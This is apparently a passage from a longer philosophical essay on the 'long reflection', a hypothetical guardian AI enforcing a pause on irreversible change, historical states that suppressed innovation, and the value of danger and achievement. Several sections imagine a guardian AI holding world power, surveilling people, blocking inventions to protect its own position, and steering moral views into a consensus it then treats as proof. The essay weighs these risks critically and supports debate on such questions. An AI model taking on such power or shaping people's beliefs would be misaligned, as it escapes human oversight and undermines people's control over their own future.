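People could avoid acting on mistaken values by postponing irreversible actions until they have thought more about what is worth doing. Ord and MacAskill call this period of thought the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, the long reflection comes after humanity has made itself safe from existential catastrophe and before humanity sets out to realise its potential.

*The long reflection as the great stagnation*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the long reflection as a period in which humanity avoids any irreversible decision. People would put off settling the stars and any attempt to build civilisation according to one particular plan. Science and debate would continue, with far better technology than people have now. In an interview reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagines some ten billion people spending 10,000 years on the question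 of what is valuable. He considers that almost no time, because humanity or its successors may be around for billions of years. Ord has suggested centuries or more, and MacAskill once mentioned a million years.

MacAskill hopes that the reflection would end in agreement on a goal that people with many different values could support. Ord requires less, since he thinks people need only be confident enough of the broad direction before each irreversible step, even if they have not finished moral philosophy.

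During a long reflection, somebody would have to stop any group that refused to wait, and a guardian AI could do it. The result would resemble Goertzel's AI Nanny, except that the delay would be for settling a moral question instead of a technical one.

### Whether anyone could run such a pause

Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that irreversible change is too common for a government simply to ban. Many small choices by different people tend to go in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Stopping this for centuries would take a world government with far more intrusive control than is needed to prevent nuclear war or deflect asteroids. People would also get used to a static world and come to think it ideal, and if ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it for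 ever.

A defender could reply that the ban need only cover changes that are irreversible even in principle, such as launching probes that nobody could catch. Languages, customs and economies could go on changing. A ban this narrow would make the pause much less oppressive, but it would also protect much less, since a gradual change in what people value could settle the future as firmly as launching a probe. Another reply is that humans lived for most of their history with very little technological change, so a static society is not alien to them. That is true, but it supports Hanson's fear that people might never bother to leave a static society.

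A guardian AI would change the objection but not remove it. The guardian would already have the power that Hanson thinks a pause would require, so enforcing the pause would not require a new world government. But the guardian would also be better than any human government at keeping that power.

Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that people could reach the reflection with the important questions still open. Ending the danger of nuclear war might take a global government, and MacAskill suggests that the people reflecting might have enhanced their own intelligence. But whether to have a global government and whether to enhance human beings are questions the reflection is supposed to answer. The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* concludes that safety and open moral options trade off against each other throughout, so it may be a mistake to treat them as successive stages.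 Installing a guardian is a clear example, because people would have to choose how to govern the world before they had reflected on it.

Stocker also expects the pause to unravel. Hundreds of generations would have to give up things they wanted for the sake of distant descendants. Anyone who expected a rival to break the pause would have a reason to break it first, and the more people expected this, the less they would gain by waiting. A guardian could prevent a race to break the pause, but Stocker regards setting up the authoritarian institutions needed for that as another decision made too early.

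He considers whether computers could make the reflection short enough to avoid these problems. By one estimate, all human thought so far amounts to about 10³⁶ computations. A computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² a second, enough to repeat all that thought in a millionth of a second. But people would first have to build the computer, and they could make irreversible mistakes on the way. It is also doubtful that ethics is a problem that more computation can solve.

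Stocker's last objection is that there may be no answer for the reflection to find. Good values can be incompatible, and he thinks the classical and Christian ideals of society have proved to be. Philosophers also tend to defend the society they live in, as Aristotle defended slavery, so those living during the pause might defend it. Stocker asks why people who enjoyed a 10,000-year philosophy project would ever want to stop.

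MacAskill has since proposed a broader idea, of which the long reflection is one version. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) describes an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares society's position to that of a teenager who does not know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help. A viatopia would have things useful for almost any goal, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. It would also keep a wide variety of futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

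This answers some of the objections. A viatopia does not have to be static, and it can be useful even if people never agree on a single goal. But MacAskill also wants it to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its structures, and he calls his list of features provisional. A guardian that protected those structures would still have to distinguish improvements from attacks and determine when people were ready to move on.

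### A stopping example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that if people went ahead with some irreversible project today, the risk of a moral mistake that ruined the future would be 10 per cent. Each century of reflection halves that risk. After *n* centuries it is 0.1/2ⁿ, so the *n*th century of waiting has removed a risk of 0.1/2ⁿ. If each century costs a fraction *c* of the future's value, another century is worth waiting for only while

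0.1/2ⁿ > *c*

The answer depends on what waiting costs:

| Cost of each century | Centuries worth waiting | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.01% risk of catastrophe during the pause | 9 | About 0.02% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the future's value | 22 | About 1 in 42 million |
| Nothing | The pause never ends | Ever closer to zero |

The middle figure is the share of reachable galaxies lost to a century's delay. Even this tiny loss ends the pause after 2,200 years. A guardian whose mandate gave no value to settling other stars, or to anything else people postponed, would count no loss from waiting and would never end the pause.

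Slower learning justifies a longer pause. If the risk that learning reduces took ten centuries to halve, people facing a 0.01 per cent risk per century from waiting should wait 61 centuries instead of nine. Making the pause safer has less effect. At the original rate of learning, a guardian that cut the risk of waiting tenfold, to 0.001 per cent per century, would extend the best pause only from nine centuries to 13.

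### Why the pause might never end

Real people would not know any of these numbers. No test shows that moral reflection is complete, because life in a society with a serious blind spot would feel much the same as life in one without. Reflection could also raise new worries as quickly as it settled old ones. Suppose that people expect each century of thought to halve a 10 per cent risk, but each century also uncovers new problems that bring their estimate back to 10 per cent. Waiting another century would always seem to reduce that risk by five percentage points while adding only a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe. They would never stop, and after a million years there would be a 63 per cent chance that a catastrophe had struck while they waited.

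Somebody also has to judge whether people are ready for the pause to end, and the people most likely to judge this are those who benefit from the pause. Philosophers and officials who supervise the reflection would lose their importance when it ended. After a lifetime spent on difficult moral questions, they could sincerely believe that the questions needed more work. People who most wanted to leave Earth or change their bodies would lose more by waiting but might have no greater say in when the pause ended.

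The guardian's surveillance could discourage the disagreement that reflection depends on. Bostrom worries that people could become blandly conventional when everything is on record. That worry is especially serious here because moral reformers often begin with opinions that disgust their neighbours. Williams would accept some loss of privacy if it helped researchers understand society, though he admits that measures taken for the sake of progress may later need reversing. Under a guardian enforcing a pause, nobody might be willing to say that a measure needs reversing.

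People learn about morality by living in different ways as well as by arguing. Williams criticises the constitutional ban on alcohol in the United States because the legislators who passed it bound later legislators, who would have seen its effects. During a pause, nobody could find out how a society of enhanced people or an independent colony worked. A guardian might forbid even small trials, since a successful one could spread. People would then have to decide whether to allow such societies without having seen one, and the lack of evidence would look like a reason to wait.

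### Feedback between AI and human beliefs

People can converge on a mistake, particularly if they all consult the same adviser, so the agreement MacAskill hopes for would not by itself prove that reflection had succeeded. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied how this could happen with large language models (LLMs), which learn from what people write and then influence what people think.

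In their mathematical model, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Everyone receives noisy evidence of their own. Users report their beliefs to the AI, which combines them and reports back. The mistake is that the users treat the AI's opinion as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. Let *p* be the confidence that comes from a participant's own evidence, *a* the AI's total confidence and *u* each user's. At the next step, these become

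*a*′ = *p* + (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*u*

*u*′ = *p* + *λ*₂*a*

where *λ*₁ is how far the AI trusts each user and *λ*₂ how far each user trusts the AI. After a round trip, the AI's earlier confidence comes back to it multiplied by (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂. If that product is greater than 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors swamp everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then almost never reaches the truth. In their numerical runs, a product of 0.9 led to the right answer, while at 1.1 all 15 runs settled on a wrong one. With 100 users, the product passes 1 once users and AI each give the other's opinion more than a tenth of its stated weight.

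They then used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to simulate 100 people and an authority that the people consulted. The authority had no knowledge of its own and only summarised the group's beliefs. The simulated people began with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. On every topic, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

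The simulation shows that feedback can produce convergence, but it provides little evidence about how firmly real people would hold their views. The simulated people followed instructions about how much to trust the authority and never encountered new evidence that could have corrected them. Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should add such evidence.

For evidence about real users, they analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. Variety in these concepts fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three model updates for which they had data, as the hypothesis predicts. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users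 and controlled for other influences, updates had a negative effect on all six measures of variety, but the effect was statistically significant on only two, neither of which was their main measure.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. Chatbot messages are also a poor guide to people's beliefs, since someone who starts using a chatbot mainly for work may mention fewer moral ideas without having changed their moral views. The study makes it reasonable to worry about feedback between AI and human beliefs, but it does not show that this feedback has locked any beliefs in.

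A guardian running a long reflection could create a much stronger loop. If it advised everyone on moral questions and then surveyed them to see whether they agreed, it could take agreement it had produced as a sign that the inquiry was finished. With eight billion users, the loop would reach the model's threshold if each side gave the other's opinion only about one part in 90,000 of its stated weight. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust probably falls as groups grow, so that figure exaggerates the danger. The guardian could reduce the danger by discounting opinions it had helped to form, but it would then need some communities that formed their moral views without consulting it.

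## States that suppressed innovation and exploration for stability

Several governments have restricted travel, trade or new technology to keep their societies stable. None of them governed the whole world or had anything like a guardian AI's power, but they are the only real cases of enforced stagnation available to study.

### Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, Japan's military rulers from 1603 to 1868, took power after more than a century of civil war. In the 1630s they made it a capital crime for Japanese people to go abroad or to return from abroad. They also expelled the Portuguese and suppressed Christianity. They feared that converts would obey foreign priests and that regional lords would use overseas trade to grow rich and buy weapons.

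The shoguns restricted firearms too, which the American writer Noel Perrin made famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543, a local swordsmith copied them, and by 1575 Japanese guns were arguably better than European ones. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Perrin's account, the Japanese gave up guns after 1637 and did without them for over 200 years. Perrin took this as proof that a society can renounce a dangerous technology, and that a "no-growth economy" can be prosperous and civilised. Watt (1979), in a review titled *a giant step back*, could not see how the episode proved the claim about growth.

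Enomoto points out that most English-language writing on the subject still relies heavily on Perrin, although the Nippon Foundation reports that Japanese historians of firearms received the book coolly. Japan did not really give up guns. They were surprisingly common in villages, where farmers used them to frighten or kill animals that damaged crops. The shogunate restricted unauthorised manufacture and ownership, but its own gunsmiths kept working. *Guns as Status Symbols*, a text from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), adds that demand for weapons fell because the wars had ended, and that officials displayed muskets in their homes as signs of rank. Lauro's *Displaying authority* (2012) likewise finds that guns increasingly appeared off the battlefield. So peace probably did as much as the restrictions to stop Japanese guns from improving. If a guardian AI kept the peace, a good deal of weapons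 research might dwindle without a ban.

Japan also kept some contact with the outside world. Dutch and Chinese merchants traded at Nagasaki, and some domains handled trade with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north. In 1720 the shogunate relaxed its ban on foreign books, and scholars then studied European medicine and astronomy from Dutch texts. By common estimates the population nearly doubled between 1600 and the early eighteenth century, and Edo, now Tokyo, grew to about a million people.

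That growth did not lead to industry. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) reproduces an index of manufacturing per person in which Britain in 1900 scores 100. Japan scored 7 in both 1750 and 1860, while Britain rose from 10 to 64. Seclusion may not have caused the whole gap, since Russia, which had far more contact with western Europe, rose only from 6 to 8. Japan could no longer defend itself. In 1853 an American squadron that included steam warships arrived to demand access to its ports, and within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen. The new government rapidly imported foreign technology, and by 1913 Japan's score had reached 20.

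### Ming China

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions through the Indian Ocean, some with more than 20,000 men, and reached East Africa. Then the government stopped the voyages. They were expensive, the Mongol frontier needed money and troops, and many officials resented the court eunuchs who ran the fleet.

Zheng He mostly followed routes that merchants already knew, and his main purpose was to display the emperor's power and collect tribute. This weakens the account, often repeated, of an empire that could have discovered the world but chose to stay at home. China also did not quickly fall behind after the voyages ended. In 1750, more than three centuries later, it scored 8 on the same manufacturing index, while Britain scored 10.

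The maritime bans were a separate and probably more harmful policy. The first Ming emperor prohibited private overseas trade in 1371, decades before Zheng He sailed, mainly to deny pirates and political rivals a base at sea. Foreign trade was legal only through official tribute missions. Coastal families who lived off the sea turned to smuggling, often with help from local landowners and officials. When the governor Zhu Wan enforced the ban strictly in the late 1540s and destroyed a major smuggling port, those landowners' allies at court had him removed, and he killed himself. Many of the smugglers became pirates. Most of the raiders who attacked the coast in the following years were Chinese, though they were known as "Japanese pirates".

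In 1567, the Ming government relaxed its almost two-century-old ban on private overseas trade, licensing merchants to sail from a port in Fujian, though not to Japan. No foreign power forced the change. The ban had led to smuggling and the disorder it was meant to prevent, and licensed trade could be taxed. A guardian AI with near-total surveillance could catch smugglers, so it might never see this kind of evidence that its policy was failing.

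### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type in Germany by about 1450, but no press in Istanbul printed books in Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script, until 1729. The usual explanation is that Sultan Bayezid II banned printing on pain of death in the 1480s and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the delay by the sultans' need for legitimacy. A ruler whom people regard as legitimate can collect more of what they produce, because fewer of them evade taxes or rebel. Ottoman religious authorities provided much of this legitimacy, and their influence depended on teaching, which they did largely by word of mouth. Printed books would have let people learn without them. In the model, the ruler's revenue is proportional to

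*θ* e^(*γθ*)

where *θ* is output relative to its level without the technology, and *γ* is the technology's effect on his ability to collect taxes. If it undermines him, *γ* is negative. Suppose that printing, freely used, would double output. The ruler then allows it without limits if *γ* is above −0.5, restricts it if *γ* is between −0.5 and −1, and suppresses it altogether if *γ* is below −1, although his subjects could have been twice as rich.

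This also explains why the same sultans welcomed firearms. Guns helped them conquer territory and made their soldiers better at extracting taxes, so both output and the ruler's share rose. In western Europe, the Church had lost much of its power to legitimise kings before printing arrived, so kings had less reason to protect it from the press. Coşgel and colleagues argue that the Ottomans relented on printing once corruption and favouritism had damaged the prestige of their religious establishment and provincial notables had become an alternative source of support.

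The supposed Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) treats it as a rumour that began in early modern Europe. Blair's (2023) tribute to Schwartz recounts how she traced the citations back to a French book of 1584 by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic and offered no evidence. She found only two surviving decrees about printing, both issued by later sultans, and neither banned it. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who were selling printed books in Arabic. The other, from 1727, authorised İbrahim Müteferrika to open the press in Istanbul. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, an Italian count who knew the language and had lived among Ottoman soldiers as a prisoner, denied that printing was prohibited and said that the Turks wanted to protect the livelihoods of their many copyists.

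Coşgel and colleagues concede that the decree's authenticity is doubtful, but they believe some severe restriction existed. According to the permission of 1727, printing would be "unveiled like a bride", which sounds like the end of a prohibition. *Printing banned by Islam?* (Pearse, 2009) reviews much of Schwartz's evidence and still concludes that there was a ban in practice. *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) finds no archival evidence for the famous decrees either, but cites several reports that Jewish printers in Istanbul, who had published in Hebrew since the late fifteenth century, could not use Arabic type. One Jewish book collector wrote in 1634 that nobody printed in Arabic type "because the Turks do not want it".

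Weak demand could explain much of the delay without any ban. Sabev describes an Istanbul bookseller who could not sell a printed edition of Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine*, even though he charged far more for handwritten copies. An eighteenth-century inventory in Florence still listed 810 copies of that edition, along with 1,967 copies of an Arabic commentary on Euclid, well over a century after the Medici press printed them. *The Order and Disorder of Communication* treats the Ottoman Empire as a society that knew about print and chose to circulate manuscripts.

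Events after 1727 fit this view fairly well. Presses in Istanbul produced only 33 titles in the rest of the century, far fewer than we would expect if a ban had been holding back great demand. But the sultan still excluded religious works, probably the ones most readers wanted, until 1802. In the decade after 1831, six new presses opened and published 278 books, more than a fifth of them religious. The evidence best supports an informal restriction of uncertain strength on Arabic type, in a society that was not eager for print anyway. The Ottoman case is therefore weak evidence for the legitimacy model, though the model may describe how rulers sometimes behave.

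### Railways in Austria-Hungary and Russia

The evidence that rulers opposed a technology is firmer for nineteenth-century railways. Acemoglu and Robinson quote the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who wrote that the Austrian state came to see railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution". The Russian tsar and his circle also opposed railways and industry at first. This is puzzling, since a richer country would have paid them more tax. Acemoglu and Robinson's answer goes as follows:

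1. A new technology multiplies output by *α*, which is greater than 1, and a ruler who stays in power can tax the gain. If nothing else changed, he would adopt it.
2. But it also weakens his hold on power. Factories enrich merchants who can pay for opposition, and new industrial towns create unrest in places where he has not stationed troops. The cost of removing him, as a share of output, therefore tends to fall from *z* to a lower figure, *z*′.
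3. If he blocks the technology, his successor will introduce it. People gain by removing him whenever *z* < *α* − 1.
4. If he has already adopted it, a successor has nothing extra to offer. People gain by removing him only if *z*′ < 0, which means that they would be better off without him in any case, perhaps because he is incompetent.
5. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate him once he has lost power. He may therefore block a change that would make the country richer as a whole.

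The ruler's decision depends on how secure he is. Suppose a technology would raise output by 10 per cent but destroy three-quarters of his advantage as the incumbent. That advantage is the average cost of removing him, and the actual cost is equally likely to be any amount up to half of output above or below that average.

| Average cost of removing the ruler | Risk of removal if he blocks | Risk of removal if he adopts | His better choice |
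|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 50% | Adopt |
| 40% of output | 20% | 40% | Block |
| 200% of output | 0% | 0% | Adopt |

A ruler with no advantage to lose adopts the technology because people will probably replace him if he doesn't. A completely secure ruler adopts it because he can enjoy the revenue without fear of being replaced. The ruler in between blocks it because he has an 80 per cent chance of keeping his present revenue if he does, and only a 60 per cent chance of keeping a slightly larger one if he adopts.

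Acemoglu and Robinson class Britain's landowning aristocracy as secure in its power, and place the Russian and Austrian monarchies in the middle group, whose hold on power was less certain and who were most likely to block innovation. They add that rulers block more when power is worth more to them, as it was to nobles who lived off serf labour, and less when falling behind invites invasion. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War in 1856 persuaded its rulers to industrialise, and the unrest they had feared came with the revolution of 1905. Despite its caution, Austria had a revolution in 1848, after which the government abolished the customs barrier with Hungary and encouraged railway building.

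The theory fits these cases, perhaps too neatly, because it is hard to measure how secure a ruler felt except by his actions. Both empires also enforced their restrictions half-heartedly, opening steam railways in the 1830s, only about a decade after Britain. On the manufacturing index, Austria-Hungary scored 11 in 1860, the same as Spain and slightly more than Italy, so hostility to railways can explain only part of its lag behind Germany's 15 and Britain's 64.

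### Rival states in Europe

If one ruler blocks an invention, a neighbour may welcome it. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has argued that this helped Europe keep innovating. Thinkers who offended one government could move or publish elsewhere, and their ideas still reached readers at home because educated Europeans read one another's work. After the Inquisition banned Galileo's books, he published his last great work on physics in the Dutch city of Leiden. Christopher Columbus took his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned it down. Coşgel and colleagues similarly argue that a European ruler who suppressed printing could expect printers to set up in the next jurisdiction.

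In *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018), Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng argue that China was usually unified and Europe stayed divided because they faced different threats. China faced one severe threat, from the steppe to the north, which a single large state could meet best. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, which no single capital could handle well. Their account is less favorable to Europe than Mokyr's, since they find that unity let China keep taxes lower and its population grow faster in peacetime. But unity also left China more exposed when something went badly wrong. This is worrying for a world under one guardian, because the guardian's errors would reach everyone at once.

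Political fragmentation does not fully explain innovation. India was politically divided for much of its history, and so was Europe for centuries after the fall of Rome, without anything like an industrial revolution. Conversely, Song China (960–1279) produced movable type and made great advances in gunpowder weapons and navigation. Defenders of the thesis can reply that the Song had powerful rivals to the north, but most states have rivals, so almost any inventive period would then fit the thesis. This objection is weaker against Mokyr's version, which also requires a shared intellectual community. Competition between states also led to deadly wars. The Thirty Years' War alone may have killed a fifth or more of the people in the German lands.

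The same freedom to move that lets a printer escape a foolish ban would let someone who wants to make an engineered virus escape a sensible one. A single state that allows what others forbid is enough to rescue an ordinary invention, but it is also enough to destroy everybody if the invention is one of Bostrom's black balls. That risk is why anyone would consider a guardian at all.

### Freezes without rivals or smugglers

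American warships forced Japan to open, defeat abroad changed Russian policy, and smugglers weakened the Ming bans. A global guardian with good surveillance would face no foreign navy and very few smugglers. Without these pressures, the same restrictions could have lasted much longer, though nobody can say how long. The shoguns' seclusion policy lasted a little over two centuries, and the Ming ban on private trade a little under two. Goertzel would let his AI Nanny rule for about as long. Neither case is direct evidence about a freeze of ten thousand years, let alone a permanent one.

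The historical rulers also blocked what threatened their own position, which a working guardian need not do. A guardian that cared only about humanity's survival would have no reason to block railways for fear that they would carry revolutionaries. Its choices might be almost the opposite of those of the Ottoman sultans, who adopted firearms at once but did not adopt printing for centuries. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a ruler whom nobody can remove is as willing to innovate as one who faces constant competition.

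That last result offers limited reassurance about a guardian AI. The secure ruler in the model adopts new technology because he profits from it, whereas a guardian whose mandate rewards only safety gains nothing from a richer world. A mandate can also recreate the ruler's motive to block technology to protect his power. Goertzel's Nanny must block technologies that threaten its work, so it would have to judge each invention roughly as the tsar judged railways, by whether it endangered its power. It would be protecting that power for humanity's sake, but the effect on inventors would be much the same.

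The choice of cases may also make suppression look more common than it was. Writers chose Tokugawa Japan, Ming China and the Ottoman Empire because those societies fell behind, and then looked for a decision to blame. They paid less attention to strong central governments that promoted new technology, such as Japan's after 1868. A fair test would begin with every long-lived centralised state, whatever became of it, and count how many tried to stop innovation. It would still miss any technology that a government suppressed so early and thoroughly that no record survives.

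## What danger and struggle are worth

A guardian AI could allow science, space travel and moral change, and still make people's lives worse simply by making them too safe. The argument for this goes roughly as follows:

1. Achievement needs difficulty.
2. Some other goods, such as courage, need real stakes, meaning that people can lose something that matters to them.
3. A guardian removes difficulty and real stakes.
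4. So a guardian removes achievement and those other goods.

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* contains a well-known defence of danger. People in the novel take a monthly "Violent Passion Surrogate", which gives them the bodily effects of fear and rage without the inconveniences. John, an outsider known as the Savage, says that he likes the inconveniences and wants "real danger". One of the world's rulers points out that John is claiming the right to disease, hunger and torture, and John answers that he claims them all.

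### A week at Chautauqua

The philosopher William James had a similar reaction to a real place. In *Talks to Teachers on Psychology* (1899), he describes a happy week at Chautauqua, a lakeside resort devoted to education, with a college, a chorus of seven hundred and no poverty or crime. He was astonished to feel relieved when he left. The place had "no potentiality of death in sight anywhere", and he decided that people need the sight of struggle.

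On the train home, James saw a workman on the edge of a tall iron structure and realised that he had been judging life as a "remote spectator". He had never noticed that labourers faced danger every day. But he also quotes Walter Wyckoff, who had joined a demolition gang and described the men's lives as "hard, barren, hopeless". James concludes that hardship makes a life significant only when the person endures it for an ideal. He also came to think that the people at Chautauqua probably had struggles of their own that he couldn't see.

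James (1910) returned to the question in *The Moral Equivalent of War*. He was a pacifist, but he thought that life with no use for hardihood "would be contemptible". He proposed drafting all young people for a few years to work in mines and fishing fleets, build roads and wash dishes. Some of this work is dangerous, and James thought it could preserve the military virtues without a war.

### Difficulty and achievement

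The philosopher Gwen Bradford defends the first premise in detail. She defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently produces a result. In *The Value of Achievements*, Bradford (2012) argues that the result cannot account for all of an achievement's value, even when it is a cure for cancer. She thinks difficulty matters because it requires us to use our will, and exercising this characteristic human capacity is good in itself. This explains why people admire someone who runs a marathon, even though nobody needed a person to cover that distance on foot.

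The value of a victory also depends on the winner's competence. In *Achievements, luck and value*, Pritchard contrasts an Olympic champion who beats a strong field with one who wins by luck. A guardian that secretly made a runner's rivals fall ill would spoil her victory, even if she never found out.

*Not Always Worth the Effort* objects that Bradford's account focuses too narrowly on the will, and proposes that an achievement can fully exercise any of a range of human capacities, so a brilliant proof that came easily could be a great achievement. If Bradford is right, a guardian would threaten achievement mainly by making life easy. On the broader account, the main threat would be that it closes off activities that use people's abilities fully, as a freeze on science would.

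Neither account requires danger. Writing a novel is hard, and a bad one kills nobody.

Robert Nozick's "experience machine" may seem to support the second premise, that some goods need real stakes. The machine would give people the experience of writing a great novel while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought they would have reason to refuse, because they want to do things, not only feel as if they had. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point in *High Challenge* (2008), one of his essays on "Fun Theory", which asks what would make a utopia worth living in. He argues that in a race it matters that the other runners are real, that you use your own skill and that you could lose. Such a race has real stakes, although losing it is usually harmless.

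Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals where only the outcome counts. He says that someone who has worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years should still take one that an alien superintelligence offers for thirty dollars.

### What a guardian would remove

The third premise runs together four things that a guardian could remove separately:

| What it could remove | A good that may need it | Would a guardian that only prevents extinction remove it? |
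|---|---|---|
| Effort | Achievement | Only if it also did people's work for them |
| Failure | Winning, and learning from mistakes | No |
| Personal danger | Physical courage | Rarely |
| Danger to all humanity | The honour of having saved everyone | Yes |

Williamson's humanoids, who do not let people drive, take away nearly everything listed in the table, but a guardian with a narrower mandate could leave most of it in place.

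In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky shows how even a little help can take away someone's control. An AI wants you to have at least a million dollars. It foresees that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. That seems a trivial gift, but if the AI would have made up any shortfall, your work made no difference. With earnings of *e* and a guaranteed minimum of *F*, you end up with

max(*e*, *F*)

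Below *F*, earning another dollar doesn't change how much you end up with. If the AI had instead given you a million dollars whatever you did, you would have *e* + 1,000,000, and every dollar you earned would add to your total, so the larger gift would leave you more in control of your life.

A guardian that prevents only extinction also guarantees a minimum, but a very low one. Suppose that civilisation's possible outcomes run from 0 (extinction) to 100 (the best future possible). With a minimum of 1, almost everything still depends on what people do, and they could still end up poor or badly governed. With a minimum of 90, their choices would hardly matter. A freeze on technology adds a maximum, *C*, so the outcome becomes

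min(max(*e*, *F*), *C*)

where *e* is now what people would bring about by themselves. If *F* is 1 and *C* is 20, the maximum takes away far more possible achievements than the minimum does. People under such a guardian should worry less that it makes life too easy than that it forbids so much of what they could attempt.

Relying on help can also weaken people. Yudkowsky notes that some children with enormous trust funds never become strong, though others do. He suggests that a powerful AI could instead give people a world with better rules that apply equally to everyone and are stable enough to plan around. People would treat these rules as they treat gravity, which they design aircraft around and don't plead with for exceptions. A guardian might make certain weapons impossible to build and otherwise leave people's lives alone. A commenter on the essay replies that such rules could be so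 complicated that living under them would feel like living under an alien mind. That is a serious problem if the guardian has to judge each new invention separately.

### A climber, a scientist and a society

Suppose a woman climbs a high cliff without a rope, believing that a fall would kill her, but the guardian has a drone out of sight that would catch her. The climb takes as much strength, skill and self-control as it would without the drone, and she can still fall and fail to reach the top, so reaching it is still an achievement. But the drone removes the danger and makes her belief that a fall would kill her false. She might be angry if she found out, because she had meant to risk her life and had only seemed to, rather like someone in Nozick's experience machine.

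The guardian could avoid deceiving her by offering a net that she was free to refuse. Yudkowsky warns in *31 Laws of Fun* that an easy way round makes a challenge feel less real, even to someone who never uses it. That loss seems small beside the deaths a net would prevent. If each climb without a rope carried a one-in-1,000 risk of death, someone who set out to make a thousand such climbs would have a 63 per cent chance of dying. Climbers do the technically hardest routes with ropes, and nobody thinks less of those climbs. For some people danger may add something that a rope takes away, and a guardian concerned only with extinction would have no reason to stop them from climbing without one.

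A scientist could lose more. Suppose she spends ten years working out how cells repair a certain kind of damage, and the guardian had the answer on her first day. If it doesn't tell her, her work is as difficult as ever and may still fail, but it adds only to what humans know. People still play chess even though computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s, but they never played it to discover something the world needed.

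Whether the guardian should tell her the answer depends on its use. If it would cure a disease, patients will die while the guardian withholds it, and Yudkowsky's argument about the thirty-dollar cure applies. If it would only satisfy curiosity, the guardian could wait until somebody asked, since Yudkowsky also thinks that telling people truths they haven't yet worked out does not always help them.

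In the third case, the guardian steps in only when everyone is about to die. Countries can still go bankrupt, choose terrible leaders and found colonies that fail. People wrote epics, built cathedrals and raised children for thousands of years before anyone could destroy humanity, so those activities evidently don't require the risk of extinction. A certain kind of responsibility might require it, because people who cannot destroy themselves have no chance to show that they can be trusted not to do it.

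That may be a real loss, but James's remarks on the American Civil War offer a way to weigh it. He thought hardly any Americans would vote to erase the war from their history, and that none would start another to gain similar memories. People can treasure what came out of a disaster without thinking the disaster was worth choosing. Later generations might envy those who lived through the nuclear age, but they would have no good reason to recreate its dangers.

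### Games and solved worlds

A scientist who refuses to ask the guardian for the answer is, in a sense, playing a game. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could put the ball in the hole by hand, but she uses a club because the rules forbid easier methods, and she accepts the rules because they make golf possible. If Suits is right, people can create difficulty whenever they want it, and a guardian that removed every necessary obstacle would still leave room for achievement.

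John Danaher builds on this in his book *Automation and Utopia* (2019), which defends a future where machines do the necessary work and people devote themselves largely to games. They would still develop skills, make friends and win or lose by their own efforts, so their lives would not be like those in Nozick's tank.

Suits himself was less sure. His Grasshopper fears that most people will not find life worth living unless they believe they are doing something useful. Games do not replace that belief, because achieving a goal that matters only within a game helps nobody outside it. A utopia would have few victims to rescue, but it would be perverse to keep victims so that other people could feel useful. People can also be useful without emergencies, for instance by bringing up children.

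In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers the extreme case, a "solved world" after a successful transition to superintelligence, where no practical task requires human effort. In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander contrasts this with the "shallow" utopias of earlier writers, which still had problems but handled them better. This would affect leisure as well as work. According to the abstract of *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), AI could do almost anything better in such a world, including people's personal enrichment. Someone who exercises to stay healthy, for example, could take a pill instead.

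Bostrom answers that much would remain, including pleasure, activities worth doing for their own sake, and purposes that people adopt deliberately, as players do in a game. Some purposes would also remain because of other people. If your friend wants you to cook her a birthday dinner, a machine can't satisfy that wish by cooking a better one.

A guardian would not necessarily create a solved world. If it froze technology, people would still have plenty of tedious work and many diseases, but they would be barred from some of the most absorbing problems in science. The loss of purpose that worries Bostrom is more likely under a broad mandate like Goertzel's, which includes abolishing disease and scarcity.

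### Children's risky play

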